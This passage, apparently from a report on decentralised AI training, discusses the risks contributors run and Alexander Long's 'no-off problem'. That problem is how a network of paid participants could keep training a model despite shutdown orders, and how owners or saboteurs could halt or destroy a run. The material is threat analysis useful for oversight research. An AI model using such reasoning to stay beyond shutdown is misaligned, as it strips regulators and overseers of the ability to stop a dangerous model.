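| Contract with a cloud provider | Misconduct that the owner could prove in court | Leaks that nobody can trace, losses above the cap, and government orders |
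| Deposit | Cheating for profit that checks often detect | Saboteurs with outside funding, and secret copying |

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a plan to start the Psyche network with approved participants and open it up later. This lets developers fix faults while everyone is cooperating. A smooth run at that stage is weak evidence that the network can withstand attackers, because the approval requirement was meant to keep them out.

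### What contributors have to trust

Contributors take risks too, because they run the project's code on their own machines. INTELLECT-2's worker software needed direct access to Docker, a program that runs other software in isolated containers. The orchestrator could choose which container each machine ran and the command that started it. Whoever controls Docker can often control the whole machine, so a hacker who took over the orchestrator might have taken over the contributors' computers.

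The machines also tested the model's answers by running Python programs it had written. Jaghouar and colleagues isolated these programs and considered this sufficient for simple problems, but they say harder tasks, such as those that use files, will need stronger isolation. The project published its code so contributors could inspect it, but few are likely to read it all or reread it after every update.

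Contributors also rely on the project for payment. When Covenant AI announced its exit, Bittensor's token fell 15% before partly recovering. Contributors who still held the tokens they had been paid lost money because of a dispute between other people.

CrowdGPT, a volunteer project from 2026, shows how much contributors can learn from a project's own documents. *Crowd-v1* describes the project's first model. The model starts with random weights, which volunteers' computers are meant to train together. The project publishes the random seed, the code that generates the weights and a SHA-256 hash for each file. Someone who took over the page could replace both the files and the hashes, but a careful volunteer could generate the weights again from the seed.

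The description gives the model's size as 657,787,392 parameters in one place and about 502 million in another, a mistake that checking hashes cannot reveal. The listed dimensions give the larger number, while the file sizes match the smaller one, so parts of the text are probably out of date.

More importantly for volunteers, the document does not cover payment, what information the program collects from their computers, who chooses the training text, or who controls the run. CrowdGPT releases the model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but the weights released so far are only random numbers. The project's stated goal is an open model, so volunteers must trust whoever publishes the trained weights to release them openly.

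Pluralis wants the models trained on its network to be "owned by the collective", but its method for preventing theft of the weights also withholds them from contributors, who could not leave with a working copy if the company failed to share the income. Contributors to Covenant-72B are in a stronger position, because Lidin and colleagues released the weights under the Apache licence and anyone can keep using them.

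### Who can stop a run

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis warns that no single party may be able to halt a model that a decentralised network of paid participants trains together. Suppose a network has 1,000 participants and a government orders 300 of them to stop. The other 700 still earn money by continuing, and they can continue as long as they together hold at least one copy of every stage of the model.

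In a workshop version called *Position Paper* (2024), Long nevertheless argues that this kind of training reduces the risks from the most advanced models. Nous Research gives a related reason to spread control. It argues that if a few closed organisations build the models, the models will follow those organisations' idea of alignment. A single off switch would also give its holder power over everyone who uses the model.

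The argument is weaker if control of the network is concentrated, as in the many Bittensor subnets where a few wallets hold most of the stake. A dangerous model may also have to be stopped quickly, and participants who earn money from it have a reason to delay. Fair Observer suggests that a network of independent contributors may be harder to beat than any country, which would give regulators a reason to worry.

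Long's problem does not yet apply to the best-known runs. Prime Intellect could have stopped INTELLECT-2 by switching off the machines that updated the weights. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B, so nobody could have continued that run without replacing those stages. Covenant-72B was more open, but it depended on a validator to select updates. An owner who wants to be able to stop a run can keep control of one job that the run cannot continue without.

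Covenant AI could also change the training settings during its run. When fewer participants took part than expected, Lidin and colleagues held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to lengthen the schedule. Later, when progress slowed, they reduced the step size for applying the averaged updates from 1 to 0.65. A participant who disagreed and kept the old settings would have drifted away from the shared model and risked failing the validator's checks.

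Bittensor may be moving closer to the situation Long describes. According to Particle News, its founder responded to Covenant AI's departure by saying the changes would produce the first "headless" subnets. If nobody runs a subnet, officials who want to stop it have no one to contact.

Stopping the training does not withdraw a model that is already public. Lidin and colleagues released intermediate weights as well as the final ones, so anyone with enough GPUs could continue training from them. The same is true of open models trained in data centres.

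The design by Long and colleagues, in which no participant ever has all the weights, would make a model easier to destroy. If the model had 32 stages with ten copies of each, the ten machines holding one stage, about 3% of the 320 machines, could destroy it by deleting their weights together, provided nobody had a backup. Saboteurs could do the same, so the network would have good reason to keep backups, and whoever held them could restart the model.
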